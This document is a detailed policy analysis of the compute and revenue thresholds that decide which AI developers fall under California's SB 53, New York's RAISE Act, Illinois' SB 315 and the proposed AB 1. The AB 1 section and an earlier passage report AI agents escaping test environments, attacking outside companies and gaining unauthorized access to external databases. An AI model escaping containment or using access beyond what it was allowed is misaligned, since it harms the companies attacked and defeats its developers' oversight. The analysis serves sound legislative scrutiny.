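Senator Wiener took SB 53's compute threshold from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. The revenue test was new. It entered the bill in July 2025 at $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used in its transparency proposal, and had risen to $500 million by 2 September. Lawmakers explained why they wanted a revenue test, but nobody has publicly explained the increase.

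### The definition from July to September

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 when it was still about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. On 8 July, Senator Scott Wiener added safety duties for the largest AI companies. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described them as applying to a few well-resourced companies, "and only to the most advanced models".

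The July text of SB 53 covered any "large developer", meaning a person who had trained, or started to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. One training run of that size brought all of the developer's foundation models under the bill, including small ones. The developer could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but had to explain in the protocol why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. Amendments agreed on 16 July limited this exception to models "incapable of" posing such a risk.

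| Text | Who was covered | Which of their models | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Developers with a model over 10^26 operations | All foundation models, unless the developer justified leaving one out | Attorney general, from 2027 |
| Amendments agreed 16 July | Same, if annual revenue exceeded $100 million | Same, with a narrower exception | Attorney general |
| 2 September | Same, if annual revenue exceeded $500 million | All foundation models | Attorney general |
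| 5 September, later enacted | All developers with a model over 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million | Only models over 10^26 operations | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |

SB 53 used 10^26 operations mostly for continuity with SB 1047. The California Legislature's July committee analysis noted that the figure matched SB 1047's and was ten times the European Union's. Wiener told a September hearing that limiting the bill to models above that threshold was consistent with SB 1047, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Neither the analysis nor Wiener cited evidence that models become dangerous at about that level of compute.

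The July text contained a finding that the 10^26-operation threshold captured the current frontier and covered only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on foundation models. The enacted law leaves this finding out. It would have been hard to defend for long, since Foley & Lardner and Jack Clark had already estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run of that size would cost $100 million or less. A developer would also have to pay for staff and experiments, but a moderately well-funded start-up could already have reached the threshold, and falling prices would let more do so.

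### Why the drafters added a revenue test and then raised it

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed the $100 million test, and Wiener agreed to it. The committee's chair was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who later introduced AB 1. The California Legislature's July analysis attributes the test to the working group's doubts about using compute alone and a wish to avoid burdening smaller start-ups.

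The revenue test does little to address the working group's doubts. Revenue is no better a guide to risk than compute, and it may be close to zero when a company trains its first powerful model, even if investors have given the company billions of dollars. The amendment also did not follow the group's suggestion to use compute as a first filter, because it dropped some developers above the compute threshold without scrutinizing their models.

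Sparing start-ups is a better justification, because the working group accepted size exemptions for that purpose. In supporting the final bill, Anthropic argued instead that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models", according to the California Legislature's September analysis. That may be true in general, but the revenue test matters only for companies that have already trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations, however unlikely that was. Limited resources are still a reason to exempt a small company with a powerful model, since it may struggle to pay for a large compliance department.

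By 2 September, the bill's revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The California Legislature's floor analysis of that version justifies the threshold with the phrase "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", which the committee had used in July for a threshold of $100 million. The phrase does not explain why a company with $300 million in annual revenue needed the same protection.

The September committee analysis lists the increase in the revenue threshold among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Yet no opponent asks for a higher threshold in the letters that appear in the analyses. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model, and in September they quoted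 the working group's warning about company size to argue against the bill.

Their July letter urged Wiener not to "capture all big foundational models", which suggests they also preferred a risk test because it could have meant less regulation for their members. Chamber of Progress also asked for a threshold based on capabilities, deployment and use, but it criticized a $100 million "compute cost threshold" that was in SB 1047, not SB 53. None of these groups proposed a specific capability test for the drafters to use.

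The increase probably dates from 29 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill with an amendment after deliberating in secret. Reporting by the San Francisco Public Press shows that the request is hard to trace further. Wiener's spokesman said the late changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet. Wiener could not recall many details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about who made individual edits.

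Two other September changes are easier to match with a request. In July, the trade groups had complained that the bill didn't define a "frontier" model and made developers justify leaving a model out. The September text defined the term and excluded every model below 10^26 operations, so developers no longer had to justify leaving one out. The groups had also objected to the attorney general's power over the definition, and the September amendments removed that power.

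At the hearing on 11 September, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener about dangerous actors with less than $500 million, who would be "under the radar". Wiener replied that training a model with 10^26 operations was very expensive, so only a limited number of laboratories did it. He did not want to give start-ups the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI, and called the result a balance. His answer is reasonable for criminals, who would ignore a disclosure law whatever its threshold, but weaker for careless start-ups, which might well comply if the law covered them.

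The committee approved the revised bill by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it the next day by 57 to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What each tier has to do

The September rewrite partly expanded the bill for smaller companies, although it is usually described as a retreat and the committee's own list presents it that way. Under the 2 September text, a developer with a model above 10^26 operations but less than $500 million in revenue had none of the main transparency duties. The final text created a lower tier for such developers. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's co-sponsors, told the hearing that this came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others.

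The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls every developer above the compute threshold a "frontier developer". Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are also "large frontier developers".

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
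| Safety framework | None required | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Risks from using models internally | No regular reports | Send summaries of assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against employees responsible for the relevant safety risks | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
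| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Developers in both tiers must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the basic report contains almost nothing about danger. A smaller developer has to publish its website address and the languages its model supports, and can leave out whether it tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

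The last row of the table matters more than the committee's description of "baseline" requirements suggests, because the section on civil penalties mentions only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek a penalty under that section. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue. The $500 million test therefore determines both how many duties a developer has and whether most of them carry a fine.

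Whistleblower protection is the one area where the law also covers models below the compute threshold. The law protects employees of a frontier developer who warn of catastrophic risk from any of the developer's foundation models. It also encourages developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models, but does not require it.

### Counting later training and affiliates' revenue

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and developers use it heavily to improve reasoning.

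Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If the next version adds another 10^25, the total becomes 1.05 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model. Without the cumulative rule, the company could keep improving a model through modest updates without ever reaching the threshold.

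The rule is less clear when different companies do the work. The July amendments counted modifications to a preceding model without specifying who had to make them. The enacted version counts those "the developer applies", so if others fine-tune an open model, that should not push its original developer over the threshold. A frontier developer must also be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the definition. On the most natural reading, a company that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune another company's very large model does not become a frontier developer.

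This protects small companies that adapt open models, but it leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the final model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Neither company used more than 10^26 on its own, so the law may cover neither. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, but it applied only when the original model was covered, so it would not have filled this gap.

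The revenue figure includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. If a laboratory earns $20 million and its parent company earns $10 billion, the laboratory is a large frontier developer. The July wording counted only the revenue of "the person" that trained the model, which might have let a rich parent avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with few sales. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer, however much it has invested.

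All of the group's gross revenue counts, including revenue from businesses unrelated to AI, and losses do not reduce it. The law does not adjust the $500 million for inflation, so rising prices will slowly lower the threshold in real terms.

### What happened to capability

Under SB 53, model capabilities affect what large developers must do, but not which developers count as large. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses "thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. It must also summarize its assessments when it releases a model.

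The committee added capability thresholds to the bill in July because developers already used them. The California Legislature's analysis from that month cites Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's report that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The committee thought outside experts could test models against published thresholds and check the companies' claims.

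Under the July amendments, developers would have had to tell the attorney general within 15 days when a model first reached one of their dangerous-capability thresholds, which counted as a critical safety incident. This provision, which the September rewrite removed, was the closest SB 53 came to a capability-based trigger, although it would have applied only to developers that met the compute and revenue tests.

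A large developer's framework still has some legal force, because the developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to comply with it. If the developer promises in the framework to add security once a model passes a certain test, it has to do so or change the framework. It may make a material change if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Because each developer chooses its own thresholds, and a strict, precise threshold is easier to enforce than a vague one, the law gives a cautious developer some reason to promise less. Publication works against this, because researchers and customers can compare frameworks and complain about weak ones. The committee acknowledged in both analyses that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

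Excluding smaller models limits the role of capability even at the largest companies. A large developer might use knowledge distillation to build a model with 5 × 10^25 operations of its own training that crosses the company's threshold for helping to make a biological weapon. The July text would have required the developer to include that model in its safety protocol, because it could hardly call the model incapable of posing a catastrophic risk. The enacted text requires the framework to cover only frontier models, so the developer could lawfully leave this one out if only the model's own training compute counts.

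### How the attorney general lost the power to change the definition

The July text would have allowed the attorney general to replace the definition of a large developer by regulation, starting in 2027. The committee expected that a new definition might use capabilities or money instead of compute alone. It reasoned that more efficient training could reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause was meant to address the same problem.

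Any new definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier" of AI. An attorney general who found that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk had to report this promptly to the legislature with a proposal, and only lawmakers could then extend the bill to those developers.

The trade groups opposed giving the attorney general "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was covered, and questioned whether the office had the expertise. They also pointed out that the attorney general "may" adopt regulations, so the office was not required to examine the evidence each year. They suggested that an annual review by a legislative committee might work better.

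The September text adopted something close to that suggestion. Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires California's Department of Technology to assess recent evidence, recommend whether to update the three definitions, and send a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards.

The department must consider every year whether to change the threshold, which the attorney general could have chosen not to do, but it lacks the power the attorney general would have had to make the change. Any change needs a bill passed by a majority in both houses and signed by the governor. An annual report makes lawmakers more likely to notice an outdated threshold, but it also gives developers who prefer the current one ample opportunity to defend it.

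### Which triggers the annual review favors

According to the California Legislature's September analysis, the department might recommend criteria based on capabilities. The statute permits this, but several of the factors the department must consider favor compute and revenue.

The department must consider how far a developer can know, "before beginning to train or deploy" a model, whether the law will apply, and aim for earlier answers where possible. This favors revenue and compute over capability tests and user counts. However, a developer can test a finished model before release, so "or deploy" leaves some room for a capability test, particularly for duties that begin at release.

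The department must also aim to make it simpler to determine what the law covers. Revenue is a standard accounting figure, although working out which companies control which others can be complicated. Compute is a single total, though people dispute what to count. A capability test requires more decisions, including how hard testers should try to draw out dangerous abilities. It could become simpler if a respected body agreed on a standard test, and the trade groups suggested the bill might allow for that.

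Capability criteria do best on outside verification, since researchers with access to a finished model can repeat a test. However, a dangerous-capability test may require expert staff, secret test questions and a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so in practice only a government laboratory might be able to verify the result.

These factors closely follow the working group's three practical considerations. The statute does not rank them or list how well a definition tracks danger as a separate factor. The department can still consider danger, because its recommendations must reflect scientific literature and serve the law's purposes. But an official applying the factors would probably keep compute and revenue as criteria and ask whether the thresholds were right.

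The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with any federal definition that is consistent with the state law's purposes. For now, this requirement could support adopting the lower European compute threshold, or the European practice of covering smaller models based on evidence of their capabilities.

Another instruction, to aim the definition of a frontier model at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", might lead the department to recommend a higher threshold. If leading developers routinely train with 10^27 operations, a model trained with 10^26 is no longer at the frontier. But the committee wanted a review partly because dangerous models might come to need less compute, and a definition that follows the frontier could stop covering those models.

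The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. The July version of the bill assigned the attorney general to warn lawmakers about this. The enacted law keeps the finding but gives nobody that specific duty, and it directs the department to focus on developers at the frontier.

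The law may also produce too little evidence about smaller models to show when that legislation is needed. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency requirements are "evidence-generating policy" that could guide later rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report republished by GovAI, also describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing further policy, and notes that since the law passed, AI models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. But the required reports concern models above 10^26 operations, so the state would have to learn about a dangerous model below that threshold from a voluntary report, a whistleblower or outside research.

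The California Department of Technology invited public comments on each of the three definitions until 1 June 2026. There was no public sign of its first recommendations by early December. The department may still meet its deadline, and it could already have submitted the recommendations without announcing them, since the law only requires it to send them to the legislature. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, with its lower compute threshold, more than three weeks before that deadline.

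## How did the RAISE Act count compute spending, and why did New York adopt California's test?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The act's duties applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that lawmakers replace this test with California's, which uses a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. She said she wanted consistency with California and clearer duties. Neither reason depends on revenue being a better measure of a developer's size than spending.

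### The model test and the developer test

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a model could qualify as a frontier model in either of two ways:

- Its training used more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
- Its developer produced it by applying knowledge distillation to a model that met the first test, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

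"Compute cost" covered only a model's final training run, so failed runs and preliminary experiments did not count. The developer estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, as under SB 1047.

A company became a "large developer" once it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Other companies had no duties under the act. The spending total mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distillations, because a model trained without distillation had to cost more than $100 million by itself to count as a frontier model.

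The $5 million floor moved from one definition to another between versions of the bill. In an earlier version from the New York State Senate, a large developer had to have trained a frontier model costing over $5 million. In the version the legislature passed, S6953-B, the floor is in the distillation half of the frontier-model definition, which is also where Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* puts it. The two versions are easy to mix up, since a commenter on Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* noticed that the download link on the Senate's website led to the first version of a bill instead of the latest.

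Where the act places the cost floor affects which models it covers. In the earlier version, a developer needed just one frontier model costing over $5 million to meet that part of the test. In the passed text, each distilled model has to exceed the floor, so a $2 million distillation is not a frontier model even if a very large laboratory makes it.

The same commenter quoted an earlier provision covering anyone who "sets out to train a frontier model" that, once trained, would make them a large developer. The passed text lacked this provision and covered only a person who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company working on its first one had no duties until it finished training.

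The act exempted accredited colleges and universities only insofar as they were doing academic research, so the exemption may not have protected a university that sold a model. A company that bought the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model, with the seller keeping none, became a large developer and took over the seller's duties, even if it had never trained a model itself.

### Three training runs at $40 million each

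In principle, a spending total can cover a company that spreads its budget over several models, each costing too little to count alone. A per-model test like SB 1047's would miss that company, and so would a revenue test if the company had few sales. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), many AI developers attract millions or billions of dollars in venture capital but have little or no revenue, and AI companies in countries such as China generally have lower revenues. The spending test could have covered both groups.

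The RAISE Act's total for compute spending also had no time limit, so money spent in 2025 would still have counted in 2030. By contrast, a company can fall back below a revenue threshold after a bad year.

However, the act counted only spending on frontier models, which made it much less effective against companies that split their budget across several models. Suppose a company trains three models from scratch at $40 million each, for a total of $120 million. None of them costs more than $100 million, so none is a frontier model, and the company's spending on frontier models is zero. The act therefore does not cover the company. A table by Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that it does, because the table summarizes the act's scope as developers with over $100 million in "compute spending".

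Cheaper compute would not change this. At Foley & Lardner's 2024 estimate of 10^18 operations per dollar, each $40 million run uses 4 × 10^25 operations, so each model falls below both the compute and cost thresholds. If prices fell until $40 million bought 2 × 10^26 operations, each model would pass the compute threshold but still fall below the cost threshold.

The result is different if the three models are distillations of another company's frontier model. Each costs more than $5 million, so each is a frontier model. The company's total spending is $80 million after the second run and $120 million after the third, so the third run makes it a large developer. From then on it must report safety incidents, and it needs a written safety protocol before it deploys another frontier model.

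Few start-ups would have reached the $100 million total through distillation, since a company spending $6 million on each distilled model would have needed 17 of them to pass it. The distillation rule mattered more for laboratories that were already large developers. If one of them spent $6 million distilling its best model into a smaller version, the act covered that version too, which a compute threshold alone probably would not have done.

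If the Act had counted compute spending across all of a company's training runs, it would have covered the company with three ordinary models. It would also have covered companies that train many weak models, which may be why the drafters did not count spending that way.

### A narrow form of equivalent capability

The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the desired answers. Amendments to SB 1047 had removed its equivalent-capability clause a year earlier, but this definition kept a limited version of the idea, because whether the act covered a cheap model depended partly on what the model could do.

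SB 1047's clause compared a model with what 10^26 operations could produce in 2024, however the developer had built it, while New York's rule compared a distilled model with the particular model it came from. New York's rule did not cover a company that matched a frontier model through its own better training methods, without using that model or its output.

This made New York's version easier to apply, because a developer knew which model to use for the comparison and could often run the same tests on both. That month, California's expert working group raised the question of whether to count the larger model's training compute towards the smaller one's total. New York's rule avoided that question by giving the smaller model its own spending floor of $5 million, which at the 2024 price buys 5 × 10^24 operations, or 5% of the compute threshold.

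The act did not specify how close two models' capabilities had to be to count as similar, or on which tasks. A distilled model might write software as well as the larger one but do much worse at everything else. It is also unclear whether "similar or equivalent capabilities" described the resulting model or the one the developer was trying to make. If it described the resulting model, a company whose distillation turned out badly could argue that it had not performed distillation as the act defined it.

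A company that trained on another developer's outputs might also not know whether the larger model had passed the compute and cost thresholds. Because the rule applied only to distillations of models that met the first test, a company could argue that a distillation of a distillation was not covered.

### How Hochul replaced the spending test

The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until December 2025, after SB 53 had become law. She opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty, and treated it as her best offer. Legislators could not accept such a large retreat from their bill, and for a time the talks seemed stalled.

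The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, then won several changes to her text. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a reasonable belief that one had happened would be enough to require a report. Their safety frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks. New York would also create an office to oversee the law, with broader authority than California had given its agency.

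The sponsors made gains on duties and enforcement, but they did not get back the spending test or the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's test for when the law applies remained in place.

In her approval message, Governor Hochul wrote that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This is a fair complaint about duties such as the one to implement "appropriate safeguards", but a weaker one about the trigger, which had precise figures for operations and dollars, although the distillation rule was vague.

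Hochul's other reason relates more directly to the definitions. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, she said that building on California's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. She signed the bill a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The following September, a White House official was still objecting to "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Using the same definitions as California partly answered that criticism, whether or not Hochul intended it to.

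Uniformity is a reasonable goal, but using the same test to decide which developers are covered saves companies only a little work. A developer that isn't close to either threshold can check its revenue for one state and its compute spending for the other in an afternoon. Most of the compliance work comes from the duties the laws impose, and the sponsors insisted on differences between the two states' duties.

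Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, writes that Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after technology companies lobbied for a weaker one. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between that pressure and the sponsors' aims. The lobbying explains why Hochul wanted a milder law better than it explains why she preferred a revenue test. The revenue test came from SB 53, which she had chosen as her starting text.

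OpenAI and Anthropic eventually supported the law. *紐約AI監管開第一槍* (張, 2026) reports that they told the New York Times that having similar legislation in two large state economies was good for the policy environment. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had lobbied against the act for a year. The trade group Tech:NYC (2026) praised Hochul's plan for the new oversight office as a "clear, consistent framework". Large developers had good reason to value consistency, but they also had less to fear from the amended law, which cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

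The sponsors presented the deal as an advance on California. Bores said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, according to Route Fifty. Their claims are plausible for the reporting deadline and the new office, but they do not apply to who is covered, because there New York gave up a test that California had never had.

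### What the chapter amendment changed

Because Hochul's agreement with the legislature had no legal force, the spending test remained in the statute for three months. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned in January that the law "as literally enacted" still used compute-cost thresholds. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it. On 27 March she signed the second bill, which postponed the start to 1 January 2027, so the spending test seems to have been in force for about eight days.

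The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the whole article. It removed the $100 million thresholds for model cost and total spending, the $5 million floor and the distillation rule. The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations but now includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new revenue threshold as identical to the one in California's SB 53.

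Four imaginary companies show how coverage changed.

| Company | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three models trained from scratch, each with 4 × 10^25 operations for $40 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Three distillations of a frontier model, each with 4 × 10^25 operations for $40 million | Large developer after the third | Not covered |
| One model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations for $300 million; annual revenue of $50 million | Large developer | Frontier developer with basic duties |
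| One model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $84 million; annual revenue of $10 billion | Not covered | Large frontier developer |

The amendment also widened the act's coverage in some ways, as the last company shows. The original act shared a weakness with SB 1047, because both would have covered fewer models as compute became cheaper. The new version has no minimum cost, so any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts, however little it cost. It also covers a developer that has only started training such a model.

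Smaller developers now also have basic reporting duties, as they do in California. But the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so the third company in the table, which previously faced a penalty of up to $10 million, now faces none under that section.

The amendment also limited the definition to general-purpose foundation models, whereas the original act covered any AI model above its thresholds. A specialized biology model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million would have been a frontier model in June 2025 but probably would not be one now.

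The university exemption also changed, and now covers only Empire AI, a public-private research computing project, and institutions in New York State. A wealthy university elsewhere could therefore count as a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model and made it available in New York, because its gross revenue from tuition, grants and hospitals may well exceed $500 million. Its overall budget did not matter under the spending test. No university is likely to train such a model soon, but the example shows how a revenue test can misclassify an organization that does little AI work.

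The new oversight office can write regulations to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency has no such broad power. The act does not appear to let the office change the compute or revenue thresholds, because those are in the statute. The office can only recommend changes to the legislature, in annual reports that begin in January 2028.

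### Registration before the law takes effect

New York requires large frontier developers to register, which California's SB 53 does not. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, and they must pay a share of the oversight office's costs. The act calls these shares "pro rata" without specifying what they are proportional to. If only a few companies share the costs, each will have a financial reason to point out a rival that should have registered.

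The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. Spangler reports that in September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the act (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

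The threshold applies to revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company close to it must decide by 1 January 2027 whether to register, before it has closed its 2026 accounts. It must also include its affiliates' revenue. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, which may help DIGIT work out which other companies' revenue counts.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have registered. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) observes that neither the law nor the state's announcement of the portal names a company it covers, so the list should be the first official source on which companies are covered. It will partly address the problem of "null compliance" under New York's earlier AI law, because the public will be able to see when a company is absent. Outsiders will often be able to check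 an absent company's revenue, but will still have trouble checking how much compute it used. Smaller frontier developers do not have to register, so the list will not provide information about them.

The penalty for failing to register is small. DIGIT can charge $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of its costs. Excluding those shares, a year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue at which a company has to register. The provision also refers to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. Its drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. The attorney general may also be able to seek up to $1 million, because the act penalizes a large developer that fails to submit a required document. A spokesperson declined to detail how the act would be enforced against unregistered companies, according to Chip Dispatch.

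Hochul also launched a research center at SUNY Binghamton, a state university, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The center's tests could influence DIGIT's recommendations to the legislature, but finding a dangerous capability in a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not bring that model under the act.

### Illinois uses the same test

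Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its heavier duties only to those with over $500 million in annual gross revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the same two thresholds.

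Illinois lawmakers, like New York's, kept California's trigger but added to its duties. Illinois is the first state to require an independent third party to audit compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its law and New York's both take effect at the start of 2027.

The revenue threshold is likely to become more important in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If smaller companies train many of those models, they will exceed the compute threshold and fall under the laws, but most will stay below the revenue threshold and avoid the heavier duties.

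## Why would California's AB 1 lower the compute line and count research spending?

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wants AB 1's strictest duties to fall on companies that can afford them. She would identify them by their spending on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. The bill would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. That change is harder to explain, because the AI incidents that led to the bill involved large developers that SB 53 already covers.

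### The incidents of 2026 and Newsom's response

*Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. One target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. According to *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026), he said OpenAI had since admitted to 79 more cases in which it lost control of a model or a model got into outside networks.

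SB 53 was supposed to ensure that the state learned of such events. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes in her summary of AB 1, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), that it is unclear whether any of them met the law's test for a mandatory report. Much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to study at least four changes to state law:

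- placing independent evaluators inside large frontier developers
- having outside organizations verify the safety documents that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, an idea from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control

All four concern duties. The order uses SB 53's term "large frontier developers" and doesn't ask whether its definition should change.

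The agency's report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", and those companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, this would include even a two-person start-up. The announcement also refers to oversight for "powerful AI models", which is probably closer to what the agency meant. Its list of main recommendations contains no figure for compute, revenue or spending.

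The report also recommends giving the state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He takes office in January and would decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

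### What AB 1 would change

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, with the attorney general's department among its sponsors. The bill keeps SB 53's two tiers. Mowshowitz describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a lower compute threshold, and strongly endorses it but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
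| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside oversight of large developers | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns and who work inside the company |

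Developers would also have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one.

Bauer-Kahan's summary limits the embedded evaluators to large developers but describes the risk assessments and faster reports as duties of "developers" in general. If the final text does the same, the compute threshold will matter more than it does under SB 53, which requires little of small developers.

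### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The summary explains the spending threshold but gives no reason for the new compute threshold. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would cover more companies and more of the model development process. The summer's incidents don't explain either change, since OpenAI and Anthropic would be large frontier developers under both definitions. But Newsom's order mentions apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and a smaller developer's model could be used in such an attempt.

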